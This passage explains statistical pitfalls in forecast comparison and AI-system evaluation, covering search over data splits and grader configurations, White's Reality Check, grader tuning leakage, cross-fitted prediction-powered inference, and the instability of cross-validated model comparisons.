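The abstract of Hansen and Timmermann's draft (2011) described the effect as "more than tripling" rejection rates. For a 5% test with one extra predictor, the draft gave a rejection rate of 14% in one place and 15% in another. The abstract of the 2012 version refers instead to "very large size distortions", but that version's figures support "more than tripling" for larger models. In their later comment on Diebold's article, Hansen and Timmermann wrote that the 5% rate could more than quadruple, which matches the result for five predictors.

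The increase is smaller than for independent tests because different splits share most of their data. With one extra predictor, searching all the splits causes about the same increase as running three independent tests and reporting the best.

Searching over splits produces the most false positives when the test sample is short. Even when the researcher searched only the splits that left 10% to 20% of the data for testing, a test at the 5% significance level gave false positives more than 10% of the time. Real improvements are easier to detect with a long test period, so a result that is significant only in a short final period is especially suspect.

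Hansen and Timmermann also showed how much the split can matter in real data. They tested whether a simple model could predict monthly US stock returns better than the historical average, and varied the start of the test period between 1934 and 2002. The test statistic ranged from −6.77, which favours the average, to 2.01, which favours the model.

One proposal is to take the smallest p-value across all the splits and compare it with the distribution of that minimum when the extra predictors are useless. For a true 5% test, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% with one extra predictor and 1.1% with two.

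Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue developed a related remedy in 2011. They calculate the test statistic at every split within a range and use either the largest value or the average, with cutoffs adjusted for the search. Their method covers both nested and non-nested models. Clark and McCracken note that most of its gains in power seem to come when relationships change over time. For example, if a predictor stops working three quarters of the way through the data, a search across splits is more likely to detect that it once worked. They add that researchers probably try only a few splits in practice, and that the effect of such a limited search is less clear.

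AI evaluators usually divide labelled answers at random, so they have many more possible splits than a forecaster whose data are in time order. Suppose an evaluator tests system A against B on each of ten random halves of the items and reports only the result most favourable to A. If the systems are equally good, the reported result will favour A in a one-sided 5% test about 25% of the time. Fixing the random seed before grading prevents the evaluator from choosing a split based on its result.

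### Searching over graders, prompts and thresholds

An evaluator who tries three graders, five prompts and four thresholds for calling an answer harmful has 60 results to choose from. Picking the most favourable of even 25 results, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, raises the false-positive rate of a one-sided 5% test to about 14%.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined research that uses language models to label text and found that deliberately selecting models and prompts could make almost anything look statistically significant. It called its estimates conservative because it tested only a limited set of models and prompts. Larger models carried less risk. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 11 configurations that varied the prompt, the number of items per request and the decoding settings. One task asked models whether reviews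 came from a person or an AI. The study treated all the reviews as human-written and counted a configuration as producing a false effect if it labelled at least 3% of them "AI".

Both papers recommend preregistration, in which researchers fix their choices before they see the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* suggests preregistering all configurations and reporting the results of each. The other paper proposes preregistering for the next language model, which has the further advantage that nobody can tune a prompt on a model that isn't available yet.

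If the search has already happened, the evaluator can use the Reality Check, which the econometrician Halbert White published in 2000. It asks whether the best of many results is better than chance alone would produce. To test whether A outscores B under any of the 60 combinations, the evaluator would:

1. Calculate the average paired difference between A and B under each combination, and record the largest.
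2. Draw requests at random with replacement, using the same draw for all 60 combinations, and recalculate each average.
3. Subtract each combination's original average from its new one, so that only chance variation remains, and record the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the recorded value is at least as large as the original maximum.

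The list must include the combinations that the evaluator tried and abandoned. Hansen refined the method in 2005, and Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf extended it the same year to identify every candidate that beats a benchmark instead of testing only the best one.

The Reality Check allows for luck in the choice of requests, but not for grader bias. If one of the 60 combinations consistently favours A's style, the test will confirm the gap given a large enough sample, even if people don't share that preference.

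### Labels that have already tuned the grader

Tuning a grader on the same labels later used to correct it hides some of its errors. In the extreme case, a grader memorises the labels of 200 of A's answers and flags 17% of the other 800 as harmful. The average human-minus-grader gap on the labelled answers is then zero, so basic PPI makes no correction and estimates A's harmful rate at 17% (95% interval about 14% to 20%), when the true rate is 10%.

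Ordinary tuning has the same tendency to a lesser degree. A least-squares correction with ten useless style features, fitted to 200 labels, will have a mean squared error about 5% too low on those labels and about 5% too high on new ones. Arawjo observes that evaluation tools built on language-model graders rarely separate the data used to align the grader from the data used to validate it, although this separation is standard practice in machine learning.

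An evaluator can sometimes use the same labels to fit a predictor and to correct it. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) gives conditions that allow this, which limit either the complexity of the predictor or how much the fit depends on individual labels. This helps explain why PPI++ can estimate its single weight from the labels it uses for the correction. A large model fine-tuned on a few hundred answers is much less likely to meet such conditions.

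The simplest safe approach is to tune on some of the labels and correct with the others. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) points out that both uses have diminishing returns, so an evaluator should usually divide the labels between them. As an illustration, suppose an evaluator has 400 labels and unlimited graded answers, and tuning on r labels leaves errors with a variance of 0.04 + 2/r. The variance of the estimate is then

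(0.04 + 2/r) / (400 − r).

The standard error is smallest when r is 100, at 1.4 points. Tuning on 200 labels gives 1.6. With a true rate of 10%, using all 400 labels without a grader would give 1.5, so the split cancels nearly all the benefit of tuning.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting avoids most of this loss by using every label for both tuning and correction. The evaluator divides the 400 labelled answers into ten groups, called folds, and tunes ten versions of the grader, each on the 360 answers outside one fold. Each version then grades the 40 answers it has not seen, so no version is corrected with its own tuning data.

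*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* applies this idea to PPI. With K folds, n labelled answers and N unlabelled ones, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/KN) Σ_j Σ_u f_j(X_u) + (1/n) Σ_j Σ_{i in fold j} (Y_i − f_j(X_i)),

where f_j is the version tuned without fold j, X_u an unlabelled answer, and Y_i the human label on answer X_i. The first part averages all the versions' grades on the unlabelled answers. The second adds the average human-minus-grader gap. Because f_j has seen neither fold j nor the unlabelled answers, its expected grade is the same on both, and the grades cancel on average as in ordinary PPI.

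In the illustration above, each version of the grader is tuned on 360 labels, and all 400 contribute to the correction. The standard error falls to about 1.1 points, from 1.4 with the best single split. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* shows that cross-fitted PPI++ is as precise in large samples as PPI++ with a fixed grader, provided that the versions from different folds become nearly identical. The 1.1 figure relies on this result.

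*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* also tested the method on real data, estimating how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. It combined satellite images with human labels for 319 to 957 parcels of land. Across 100 random divisions of the data, cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either a single split or the labels alone, and the intervals varied less in width and position. *CollabEval* (2026), which applies the method to AI evaluation, likewise notes that a single split uses labels inefficiently when there are few of them.

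The main practical danger is leakage between folds. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* warns against preprocessing the data or choosing tuning settings on the whole labelled set before dividing it. A person who reads all 400 labelled answers and then writes a grading prompt has used every fold, and rotating the folds afterwards can't undo that. The evaluator must either have an automatic procedure choose the prompt afresh within each fold or set some labels aside. Rewordings of the same request, and both systems' answers to it, should also stay in the same fold.

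Cross-fitting also takes more computing time. Ten folds require ten rounds of tuning, and grading 1,000 unlabelled answers with all ten versions of the grader takes 10,000 grades. If a grade costs a cent, the grading is still cheap compared with human labels, but the tuning is expensive if each round fine-tunes a large model.

### Comparing fitted procedures by cross-validation

Cross-validation uses the same rotation to measure how well a fitted procedure predicts. An evaluator might use it to choose between two ways of correcting a grader. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that each observation affects the cross-validation estimate both through its own test result and through the models it helps to fit. Error bars that treat the model as fixed include only the first effect.

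Estimated performance can vary with both the sample and the random choice of splits. Dividing the data into K folds tests every observation equally often, so to a first approximation the choice of splits adds no variation, whatever the value of K. Repeatedly drawing random test sets does add some, because chance determines how often each observation appears in them. Using folds therefore leaves a researcher less to gain from trying different random seeds.

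Comparisons raise a further problem. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that two procedures can each be stable enough for valid cross-validated intervals while their difference is not. Their measure of relative instability is

r = n·γ / σ²,

where n is the size of each training set. The quantity γ measures how much replacing one training observation changes the loss on a new observation, apart from any change in the average loss. The quantity σ² is the variance across test observations of the expected loss, or of the expected loss difference in a comparison. The usual intervals are valid in large samples if r shrinks towards zero.

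For a single lasso regression, σ² stays roughly constant as the data grow, and the relative instability r goes to zero. But two lassos with slightly different penalties make increasingly similar predictions, so the variance of their loss difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². The effect of replacing one training observation doesn't shrink fast enough to match, so r grows at least as fast as √n. Nested models pose a similar problem, because their differences also vanish as the two models converge.

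Bayle and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations with ten predictors, six of them useless, and training sets of 90 to 90,000 observations. The confidence intervals for one procedure's error had accurate coverage, but those for the difference between two similar procedures were much too narrow. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, gave stable comparisons in the same kind of simulation. Bayle and colleagues make no claim about other methods and leave open whether relative instability always makes the intervals invalid.

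A cautious alternative needs only a valid interval for each procedure separately. To get a 95% interval for the difference, the evaluator calculates a 97.5% interval for each procedure's error. The lower limit for the difference is the lower end of the first interval minus the upper end of the second, and the upper limit is the upper end of the first minus the lower end of the second. If the two intervals are 0.150 to 0.170 and 0.152 to 0.172, the interval for the difference runs from −0.022 to 0.018. With equal standard errors, this interval is about 60% wider than an ordinary unpaired one, and the disadvantage is greater when the two procedures tend to fail on the same items.

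This problem affects evaluators more when they choose between two fitted corrections than when they compare two finished AI systems. If the systems and the grader are frozen, the comparison involves no refitting, so the ordinary paired interval for the difference in grades remains valid.
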